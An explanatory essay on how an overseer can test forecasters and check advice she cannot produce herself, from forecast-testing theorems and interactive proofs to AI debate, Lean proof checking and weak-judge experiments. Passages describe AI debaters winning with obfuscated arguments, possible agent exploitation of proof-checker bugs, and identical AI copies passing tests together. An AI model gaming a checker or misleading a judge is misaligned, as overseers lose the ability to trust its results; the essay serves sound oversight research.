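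In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) describe a test in which the expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, such as the share of wet days over the following year. They show that an expert who knows the process will pass and that an uninformed one can't manipulate the test, as long as the process is of a kind that people can learn about from data and then predict. No such test exists if the process could be anything. A 2007 talk abstract from the Technion describes the permitted class as covering all processes used in Bayesian statistics, so the restriction still allows a wide range.

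An uninformed forecaster has trouble naming a date if, for example, the weather repeats in a cycle that could have any length. An expert who knows that the cycle lasts 30 days, but not its pattern, can name day 30, watch until then, and forecast the next 20 days exactly. An uninformed forecaster can pick a date at random, but some cycles are so long that he will almost certainly pick too early and have to forecast days unlike any he has seen.

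This expert isn't much use to the overseer, though. By day 50, when he has passed, she has watched 20 days in a row repeat the first 20 and can work out the rest herself. To be useful after passing, an expert has to know more than the overseer can work out from the data by then.

### A year to learn and twenty days to test

Suppose instead that everyone knows the weather repeats every 365 days, but only one advisor knows the pattern. The overseer needs a full year to learn it. The advisor predicts whether each of the next 20 days will be wet or dry, and he gets all of them right. Someone guessing would have had about one chance in a million of doing so. After this test, the overseer can rely on him for the other 345 days, which she still can't predict herself.

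During those 345 days, his advice is valuable and tested. This is possible because testing one claimed pattern takes much less data than finding the right one among all possible patterns. It also depends on what she knows about the weather in general. If each day might be a fair coin toss, a true expert might have to say 50 percent every evening, and a test that required 20 correct calls would almost certainly reject him.

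Passing a test on 20 days doesn't show that an advisor can forecast the other 345. An advisor with a perfect forecast for the next 20 days and nothing beyond them would also pass. The theorems on testing compare experts who know the whole process with people who know nothing, so they don't cover an advisor who knows only part of it.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can predict from examples, has a related result. In Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, a theory is a set of rules for answering yes-or-no questions, and it is falsifiable to the extent that there are patterns of answers it can't explain. Balduzzi proves that

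predictive risk ≤ 1 − falsifiability.

The *predictive risk* is how much more often the best learning strategy errs than whichever of the theory's rules turns out to be most accurate. Suppose the theory is that the answer is always yes or always no. On 100 random answers, the better of these two rules is wrong about 46 percent of the time. Balduzzi's measure of falsifiability is twice that rate, or 0.92, so the learner errs at most about 8 percentage points (1 − 0.92) more often than the better rule. With 10,000 answers, the limit falls below 1 point. A theory that can explain any pattern has a falsifiability of 0, so the bound places no limit on the learner's extra errors.

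Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, measure the same thing by a theory's *VC dimension*, the largest number of observations that the theory might fit however they turn out. They imagine someone presenting experiments that support a theory to a skeptical user, who asks whether the results could ever have contradicted it. For the theory that the weather repeats yearly, the VC dimension is 365, because any single year fits. The overseer also needs 365 days to learn the pattern, but an advisor who names a specific pattern can be wrong on the first day. So even if the overseer can falsify a theory only once she has enough data to learn from it, she can test an expert who uses the theory much sooner.

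### The average of all the theories

In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) gives an exact condition for testing in finite time. He calls the set of theories that might be true a *paradigm*, and the overseer rejects any expert whose theory lies outside it. A paradigm is *testable* if, however small ε is, some test meets three requirements. First, a true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Second, for every strategy an uninformed forecaster might use, there is a theory in the paradigm under which he passes with probability at most ε. Third, the expert's theory determines in advance how many days the test will take.

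The condition involves an imaginary outsider who knows the paradigm but not which of its theories is true. She spreads a prior over the theories and forecasts with their average, *Q*. The paradigm is testable if and only if, for every ε > 0, she can choose her prior so that

sup over *E* of |*Q*(*E*) − *P*(*E*)| ≥ 1 − ε, for every theory *P* in the paradigm.

So the outsider's average must differ almost completely from every theory that went into it. Coin tosses provide an easy example. Suppose each theory in the paradigm specifies one exact chance of heads, and the outsider thinks every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. An expert who names 75 percent is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 75 percent. The outsider gives that exact value a probability of zero, so the two disagree as much as possible.

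The condition fails if experts may also say that they are uncertain about the coin. The paradigm then includes the theory that every value is equally likely, which is the outsider's own theory. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, study this paradigm, which consists of all processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. They show that an uninformed forecaster can manipulate any test with a fixed deadline, even though anyone can learn the coin's chance of heads as accurately as they like by watching enough flips. They also construct a test that he can't manipulate, but it requires endless data. An overseer who wants a verdict by a fixed date should therefore ask the expert for a single value for the coin's chance of heads.

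### Beating the outsider

When a paradigm is testable, Pomatto shows that the overseer can use a likelihood-ratio test. The expert passes if his theory gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than the outsider's average did:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) > *Q*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Suppose an expert says a coin has a 75 percent chance of landing heads. He passes the test if 100 tosses give from 66 to 84 heads. If he is right, he will pass 97 percent of the time.

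An uninformed forecaster must also name a number. If the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything, every count of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Any number he names passes on at most 21 of those 101 counts, so his chance of passing, averaged over all coins, is at most 21 percent, even if he picks his number at random. For at least one coin, then, his chance is no better than that average. Pomatto's general proof works the same way. If theories were unrestricted, the forecaster could pass almost every time by taking the outsider's own forecast and removing one sequence. He can't do that here because he may announce only a single chance of heads.

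With more tosses, an uninformed forecaster is less likely to pass the test and a true expert is less likely to fail it. In the table, the expert gives heads a 75 percent chance, and his lead is calculated assuming that exactly three in four tosses were heads.

| Tosses | Chance that a true expert passes | Uninformed forecaster's best average chance | Expert's lead over the outsider | Outsider's typical error on the next toss |
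|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 21% | 3.2 bits | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% | 6.5 bits | 0.4 points |

By the end of the longer test, the outsider's forecasts are almost as good as the expert's, but she learns slowly enough that his lead keeps growing, which makes him testable. If her prior had given his exact theory a weight of one in a million, his lead could never have passed 20 bits. A growing lead also matters in a test that Colin Stewart proposed in 2011, which uses the overseer's own prior instead of an imaginary outsider's. Pomatto explains that Stewart's test works if the squared differences between the overseer's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to infinity. Her forecasts may still converge to the expert's, as long as they don't do so too quickly.

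Pomatto also proves that no other kind of test is better. For a given amount of data and a given chance of passing true experts, some likelihood-ratio test minimizes the chance of passing that uninformed forecasters can guarantee themselves. The required ratio may differ from 1 and may vary with the theory. If the test has a fixed deadline, the overseer can ask the expert for one forecast at a time instead of a whole theory in advance.

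*Markov processes*, in which the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on today's weather, also form a testable paradigm. Theories that all stay close to some reference forecast do not form one. If the reference is a possible truth and no expert expects to gain more than 1 bit on it over the whole future, Pomatto's inequalities imply that no test can bring both kinds of error below about 15 percent. This limit applies to any single yes-or-no question when the reference puts the chance of yes at 50 percent, since nobody can expect to gain more than 1 bit on it. A correct warning that a dam will fail could save thousands of lives, but one warning is too little evidence for a good test.

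An overseer who already has a forecast can build a paradigm around it by admitting only theories that disagree with hers almost completely about the whole future. She then tests those theories against her own. Pomatto proves that this paradigm is testable and that no larger testable paradigm contains it. However, the overseer turns away experts whose theories are fairly close to hers, including some who are right.

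### Letting harmless theories pass

Echenique and Shmaya avoid the problem by allowing the overseer to be fooled when it does her little harm. The rule of rejecting an advisor who falls 10 bits behind her own forecasts roughly illustrates this. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day, and she always forecasts a 50 percent chance. An advisor who always says 90 percent loses about 0.74 bits a day, so she rejects him after about two weeks. One who always says 51 percent would last about 95 years, but his forecasts would hardly ever change what she does.

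If the stakes are similar every day, false advice lasts longest under this rule where it matters least. The rule protects her much less if she could lose everything on one evening, before the advisor has fallen far behind. Echenique and Shmaya's guarantee is about harm to decisions instead of bits, but it also compares the new theory only with the one she started with. They also find versions of their test under which a society whose members start with different theories accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

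### Paying only for valuable knowledge

Earlier results had shown that any contract attractive to every informed expert would also attract uninformed ones. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) argue that someone who knows the true probabilities is not necessarily a valuable expert, because those probabilities may not help the person paying. If she only needs to attract experts who are valuable to her decision, she can keep the others out.

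Suppose an overseer thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 percent, and a valuable expert would know whether the true chance is at most 20 percent or at least 80 percent. She offers a contract in which the advisor says "wet" or "dry", gains $1 if he is right and loses $2 if he is wrong. An informed expert expects to gain at least $0.40. An uninformed advisor's best protection is to flip a coin, which loses him $0.50 on average whatever the weather, so he declines the contract.

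An expert who knew that the chance was exactly 50 percent would decline too. The impossibility theorem doesn't allow this, because it requires the contract to attract every informed expert. But his forecast wouldn't have changed her estimate. The contract works because none of the possible truths is near 50 percent, which is what she would estimate without an expert. Babaioff and colleagues give fairly tight conditions of this kind, which concern whether mixtures of possible truths are also possible. They argue that when the conditions fail, an expert isn't guaranteed to be valuable.

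The same condition doesn't settle whether a test without payments is possible. Pomatto gives the example of a paradigm that restricts only the first day's chance of rain, which must be below 25 percent or above 75 percent. This paradigm has a gap but isn't testable.

*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) defines an expert by what he can find out. In its example, the expert receives 250 to name which of two outcomes won't happen, and is fined 600 if it does happen. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he expects to lose 50, the same as someone who flips a coin. But he can pay 50 for an experiment that gives the right answer three times in four. This cuts his expected fine from 300 to 150, so he expects to gain 50 after paying for the experiment. If he already thinks one outcome has a chance of a third or less, he can name it without running the experiment and expect to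 gain at least 50. He therefore always accepts the offer, while an uninformed person who can't run the experiment expects to lose 50 and refuses.

Whether this contract works depends on how cautious the uninformed person is. Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that he judges a contract by its worst case. If he instead has confident beliefs and the overseer doesn't know what they are, any contract that attracts every real expert will also attract some uninformed people. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the overseer can still make the share of beliefs that would lead an uninformed person to sign as small as she likes, if the real expert can acquire very precise information and she offers large enough rewards and fines.

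### Setting experts against each other

With two or more advisors, an overseer can use each one's forecasts to expose the others' mistakes. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a *cross-calibration test*. Every evening, the advisors simultaneously announce the chance of rain for the next day, each choosing from a fixed set of narrow ranges. The overseer then groups the days by the combination of forecasts. If one advisor says 40 percent and another says 30 percent on many of the same days, the share of those days with rain can't match both forecasts.

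This catches an advisor who would pass an ordinary calibration test. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, and an advisor says every evening that the chance of rain the next day is 50 percent. He is calibrated when judged alone. But it always rains on the days when he says 50 percent and a rival who knows the pattern says 100, so he fails.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes the test with probability 1, whatever the other advisors do. If a true expert is present, an uninformed advisor fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small set of true processes. To pass alongside the expert, he would have to give nearly the same forecasts on all but a finite number of days, which he could not do without knowing the process. He will probably fail after a finite time, but there may be no limit on that time that holds for all his strategies. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan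 Weinstein independently developed a comparison test that does have such a limit. It assumes that one of two advisors is a true expert and picks the one whose forecasts gave the outcomes a higher probability.

The overseer may not know whether any of the advisors is informed. For this case, Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their test. If the advisors randomize independently, at most one can pass on all but a topologically small set of sequences, even if none knows anything. However, the stricter test will reject some true experts, and the one advisor who passes may still be uninformed. Barreras and Riascos (2016) report in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* that Olszewski and Sandroni proved that two uninformed advisors can independently pass a comparative test, even with endless data.

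Barreras and Riascos suggest a contract that works with a single outcome. Each advisor gets the difference between his rival's Brier score and his own, plus a small bonus. Suppose the difference is worth $100 a point and the bonus is $5. An advisor who knows the true chance of rain expects at least $5, because no rival can expect a better score. An uninformed advisor thinks the true chance could be 20 or 80 percent and that his rival might know which. His safest forecast is 50 percent, but if the rival knows, the uninformed advisor expects to lose $9 on the scores, or $4 after the bonus. A cautious advisor would therefore refuse the contract. Barreras and Riascos also give a version for two partly informed advisors that only the better informed one would accept.

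The contract relies on each advisor's uncertainty about what the other knows. If two uninformed advisors both say 50 percent, their scores are equal and each collects $5. Feinberg and Stewart's test has a similar weakness, since advisors who coordinate their random choices can act as one forecaster and pass together. Human advisors would have to arrange this, but two copies of the same AI model might give identical forecasts without coordinating. An overseer who wants competition to expose ignorance therefore needs advisors that are unlikely to make the same mistakes, and she may struggle to tell whether she has them.

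## Checking an answer one could not have found

A forecaster who knows more about the weather than the overseer can show it only by making forecasts that come true. If an advisor's advantage is computation, its answer already follows from things the overseer knows, so it can sometimes give her evidence that she can check without waiting for an outcome.

Suppose an overseer wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. If she tries dividing by one prime after another, she will succeed on the 169th try. If an advisor suggests 1,009 and 1,013, she can check the answer with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method would let it recover them from their product within a lifetime.

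Yes-or-no questions of this kind belong to a class that computer scientists call *NP*. Whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a proof. Most experts believe that NP contains questions that P doesn't, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

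A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is yes. An advisor who says that an exam timetable without clashes exists can show it to the overseer, but one who says that none exists may have no short proof to offer. Overseers often want to know that something doesn't exist, such as a security hole in a program or a patient whom a drug would harm.

### Two road maps and a secret coin

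In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, which can establish some claims for which nobody knows a short proof. A *verifier*, who can flip coins, questions a *prover*, who may have far more computing power. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots of one produces the other. A prover can show this by giving the renaming. To show directly that two graphs differ, the prover would have to rule out every possible renaming, and for 100 dots there are about 10¹⁵⁸.

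Suppose each graph is a map of six towns and six roads. On map A the roads form a single ring, and on map B they form two separate triangles. The difference is easy to see with six towns, but imagine a verifier who can't see it, as might happen with thousands. The prover says the maps differ, and she tests him as follows.

1. She secretly flips a coin, and picks map A for heads or map B for tails.
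2. She shuffles the names of the towns at random and lists the roads under the new names.
3. She sends the prover the list and asks which map it came from.
4. She rejects his claim if his answer doesn't match the coin.

If the maps differ, a capable prover always answers correctly, in this case by following the roads from any town and seeing whether he gets back after three steps or six. If the maps are the same, every shuffled list is exactly as likely to have come from A as from B, so he can only guess the coin and will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If he answers all 20 correctly, a verifier who began at 1,000 to 1 against the claim would end at about 1,000 to 1 in favor.

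The method works because she asks questions whose answers she already knows, and which he can answer reliably only if his claim is true. An uninformed forecaster can pass many tests by guessing at random, but that doesn't help this prover, because a random guess is still right only half the time. He could cheat if he saw the coin, so she has to keep it secret. She also can't convince a third person by showing a record of 20 correct answers, since she could have written it herself.

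IP = PSPACE, one of the main theorems about interactive proofs, means that a verifier with polynomial time can check any answer that a computer could reach with a polynomial amount of memory, even if reaching it would take longer than the age of the universe. The prover may then need that long too. In lecture slides, Jin (2024) contrasts proofs of this kind with a 2008 theorem by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Their prover needs only polynomial time, and their verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question, as long as the computation can run largely in parallel.

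### Buying a trained model

Both sides can read the two maps in full, but most advice concerns a world that the overseer sees only in samples. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who says he has collected good data and trained a good AI model on it. If the buyer tries the model and finds that it is right 80 percent of the time, she still doesn't know whether to buy it, because the best possible model might be right 81 percent of the time or 99 percent.

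A proof that the seller ran his training program correctly wouldn't help her much, since his data might be skewed or the training might have gone badly. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, therefore ask for a proof about the result. Write L(*h*) for the share of cases that a rule *h* gets wrong, and L(*H*) for the lowest share that any rule in some class *H* can achieve. The buyer wants to know whether

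L(*h*) ≤ L(*H*) + ε.

An honest seller should probably convince her when this holds, but even a dishonest seller with unlimited computing power should almost never convince her when it doesn't.

This is easy if she knows that some rule in the class is nearly perfect. She can try the seller's model on 200 fresh cases and accept it if it gets at most 10 wrong. A model that errs 2 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of failing, and one that errs 10 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. She needs 200 cases whether the seller trained the model on a thousand examples or a billion.

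If the buyer doesn't know how good the best rule is, the seller has to convince her that no rule does much better than his. Suppose every rule says that a patient is ill if a blood test is above some cutoff, and the seller's cutoff is wrong for 20 percent of patients. He points to two groups, each 10 percent of all patients: ill people who score below 40, and healthy people who score above 60. Any cutoff up to 60 wrongly calls everyone in the healthy group ill, and any higher cutoff misses everyone in the ill group. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 10 percent of patients, so the seller's error rate is at most twice the best possible. The buyer only has to check the sizes of the two groups on her own sample of patients.

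When a rule has many cutoffs, checking it takes far fewer cases than learning it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for a rule with *d* cutoffs, a buyer who accepts this factor of two needs about √*d* cases to check it, while learning it takes about *d*. With 10,000 cutoffs, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Another of their results concerns a buyer who sees only random cases, while the seller can look up any case he chooses. Computer scientists generally believe that nobody can efficiently learn a broad class of rules that includes decision trees from random cases alone. The buyer can ask the seller to look up particular cases, and she includes some whose answers she already knows from her own sample. He can't tell which ones she knows, so she catches him if he lies, as with the secret coin. She gets a nearly optimal rule that she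 probably couldn't have learned by herself in a reasonable time, though the proof assumes that all possible inputs are equally likely.

Checking an answer isn't always less work than finding one. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct classes of rules for which a verifier needs about as many cases as a learner, whatever the prover knows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) later added more examples in which a prover's help saves work. In all of these examples, the verifier needs her own trustworthy access to the kind of case she cares about. A hospital has this access when it tests a diagnostic model on its own patients, but a government has no sample of what a new kind of AI system will do after release.

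### Two AI systems and one judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. Suppose Alice says that a program prints 7 after a million steps, and Bob says it prints something else. Alice states what the computer's memory held halfway through, and Bob picks the half where he thinks she made a mistake. They split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

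The judge was able to check a million steps by looking at one, but only because the opposing debater knew which one to show her. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains what can go wrong when they don't.

Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that she is wrong. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to choose a range to dispute without knowing where the factors are. They divide that range into ten, and so on for hundreds of rounds, until the judge checks a single number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins. Her case is an *obfuscated argument*,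 which has a flaw that Bob knows is there but can't find. If the rules allowed it, he could show the judge the fast test, but for many questions he would have no such test. Elizabeth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published one solution in 2024, which is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Honest debaters can then win without unlimited computing power, but someone who submits a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works.

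*Prover–estimator debate*, from 2025, has Bob give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. If exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither of them knows which, he says that each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and that all ten can't be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether 90 percent is too high or too low. She will probably pick a true claim, for which he is off by only 10 points. If she splits that claim into ten more in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little. If Alice is honest and knows whether each claim is true, Bob can't keep denying her claims. The rewards grow each round and the judge decides the last round, so she eventually wins back more than she has lost.

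Bob could still defeat an honest argument by expressing a little doubt about many claims at once. To prevent this, the argument has to be *stable*, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 percent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 percent doubt about the conclusion. But if each step of a 100-step proof has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof is certain to contain an error. Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence therefore tend to be more stable than long chains of deduction. Alice will lose with an unstable argument even if it is correct, which is a false rejection.

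The methods ask different things of the judge and of an honest advisor.

| Method | What the judge needs | What the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Graph protocol | Secret coin flips and time to shuffle the names | Enough computing power to tell the graphs apart |
| Proofs about trained models | Her own random sample of relevant cases | Polynomial time and data |
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Correct judgment of one small step | Unlimited computing power |
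| Debate with a full written argument | Correct judgment of one small step | Polynomial time, and every step written out |
| Prover–estimator debate | Correct judgment of the smallest claims | For Alice, a stable argument and the answer to every claim in it; for Bob, more computing power than Alice |

Bob's extra work in the last row can be large. The bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove grows with *q*·2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of claims into which Alice splits each question. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten. The method has an advantage over writing everything out when ρ is much smaller than *q*, so it needs enough claims for stability but few enough for Bob to handle. The theorem was also hard to check. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake.

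Both kinds of debate rely on the judge answering the smallest questions correctly. If people consistently overestimate how much a laboratory test reveals about an AI system's behavior elsewhere, even a perfect debate will lead them to the conclusion that follows from their mistake. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate also concerns the share of questions that the trained system answers correctly, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to the most important one. Trials with human and model judges have produced some encouraging results, but they can't show how well debate works on questions nobody can answer.

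### The dispute over checking an AI's plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that people won't be able to check the advice they most need. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an updated version of his essay, "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. He calls an output of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) pivotal if, roughly, it could save the world from dangerous AI. Such a plan would be valuable because the AI knew things about the world that people didn't, which is also why people couldn't work out all the plan's effects. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that area.

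Yudkowsky compares this with showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because they didn't know the physics it relies on. They could build one and feel the air, much as Goldman's untrained observer can see that a repaired air conditioner runs. But testing an air conditioner this way is safe, and Yudkowsky is writing about plans that might kill everyone if they failed.

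Yudkowsky's argument is strong against an overseer who tries to inspect a plan and foresee all its consequences, but it doesn't show that every other kind of check must fail. The verifier with the two maps can't follow the prover's reasoning, yet she still catches a false claim. To check a plan in a similar way, though, people would have to say precisely which consequences matter and trust their own judgment of the smallest pieces. No one has done this for a plan on the scale he has in mind.

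John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, disputes the idea that checking an answer is easier in general than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he notes that people often take this idea from NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. That is easy to do, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

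Paul Christiano, who has long worked on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, replied that an overseer doesn't need to judge every program. If she asks for one that stops and can't follow the one she receives, she can ask for another. Other commenters added that she can ask for a proof along with the program and reject anything whose proof is too hard to check. This protects her, but she will reject some correct programs, and it works only if the advisor can find a solution that is easier to check.

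Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for programs that seem fine to her and aren't. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If they faced execution for missing one, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad paper. He agreed that it can be extremely hard to tell whether software is secure. But once someone points out a security hole, others can usually confirm it quickly, so an overseer can use AI systems to look for holes and check what they find. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the trick after someone explained it.

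This is a good reason to expect help from rival advisors, but another commenter noticed that confirming a reported hole does not confirm that no others remain. An overseer who fixes every hole her AI systems report will eventually receive no more reports, either because the program is secure or because none of the systems can find the next hole. Obfuscated arguments show that AI systems can fail to find a flaw even when everyone knows that something is wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the overseer can survive a hole she missed. Most companies can, but Yudkowsky's argument is about cases in which nobody could.

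In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth adds that people often can't say what they would be checking for. He couldn't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best for him by his own long-term values, and he couldn't tell whether a supposed proof made the right assumptions about those values. He also imagines a product that works only if each of 100 workers does a job correctly. If each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the product will fail about 63 percent of the time. When it does, the chance that a particular worker was at fault rises only from 1 percent to 1.6 percent, so that worker learns almost nothing about their own work from even a clear failure. Wentworth therefore expects people who delegate safety research to AI to get work that is bad in ways they don't notice, though he thinks delegation has a real chance of succeeding.

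Some people reply that most purchases do have hidden flaws, but that this doesn't make delegation a mistake. A buyer can't check everything about a refrigerator, but she would do far worse if she tried to build one. This argument depends on delegation being better than the alternative. It usually is for refrigerators, but when the decision is whether to release a dangerous system, the alternative may be to wait. Another reply is that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody can state it precisely enough for a computer to solve, even with unlimited time. Theorems about NP, interactive proofs and debate barely apply to such a question until someone breaks it into claims that a judge can recognize as true or false.

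### Hundreds of proofs and what a checker settles

Mathematicians can state most of their questions precisely, and in 2026 AI systems gave them more answers than they could read. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

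About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. The three manuscripts with the sign error came without Lean code. Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign, because a small program called the *kernel* tests every step against fixed rules. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". The kernel's result is the same whether a proof came from an expert, a careless student or an AI system trying to deceive.

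An overseer still has to make sure that the kernel really checked the theorem. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, include running the code and looking at which axioms it uses. Without the second check, someone could list the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Running the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it. He succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

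The kernel can also contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that could have made it accept false proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that AI agents have become very good at finding such weaknesses, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

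Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that its rules never lead to a contradiction. When the Riemann proof appeared in November, mathematicians checked it with con-leche, so an AI system had written both the proof and a program used to check it. The official Lean kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, so the AI was not entirely vouching for its own work, but a bug in that kernel could in principle affect both checkers. Lean's developers reduce this risk by offering several checkers that different people wrote separately, and a version of con-leche in another programming language. A false proof would have to get past all of them, which is much less likely if they don't share mistakes.

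Even a perfect checker settles only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file. Lean's reference manual treats what the statement means as a separate question. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If the statement required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no *n* would qualify, and the statement would have a very short proof.

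In the OpenAI release, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the main theorem of the paper. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could have assumed it did.

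Comparing a statement with what its author meant can take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's main library. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. If one of them were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, and the theorem would be false.

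People can save some of this work by reusing definitions that experts have already checked. Writing the right statement is much harder outside mathematics. A government that wanted a machine-checked proof that an AI system was safe would first have to define "safe" in terms of the system's code and everything the system might affect. It would then face Wentworth's problem with the refrigerator, because the kernel couldn't detect whether the definition left out something important.

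A checker also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes mathematicians who advised the company calling the papers "the beginning, not the completion". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but worry that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would do lasting damage. Someone who understands a proof can often see whether it would survive a small change in the assumptions, while an overseer who knows only that the kernel accepted it would have to ask the advisor for another proof.

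## Experiments with overseers weaker than their advisors

A patient can't use a proof checker to decide which treatment to take, so she may have to judge the advice by questioning the advisor, hearing from a rival advisor or looking things up. To measure how well this works, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, recruit a judge who doesn't know them, and give her an advisor who knows more. In some early experiments, the advisor had read a long story and the judge hadn't. In more recent ones, the judge has been a layperson with a question about surgery, or a small AI model supervising a larger one.

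Researchers need to know the right answers to score the overseer, so these experiments can use only questions that somebody can already check. They show how well an overseer does when she can't check an answer herself, but they don't show how well she would do on questions that nobody can check.

Interpreting a judge's score also requires baselines, such as her score without help and the advisor's own score, which she could match by accepting every answer. Suppose she scores 55 percent alone and 70 percent with an advisor who is right 75 percent of the time. She gains 15 points from the advice, but she would gain 20 by accepting every answer.

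### Debate with human judges

In 2023 and 2024, several trials compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse under consultancy when the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

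*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger trial, which recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. About half the judges started with a mistaken general view of the subject. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

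| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
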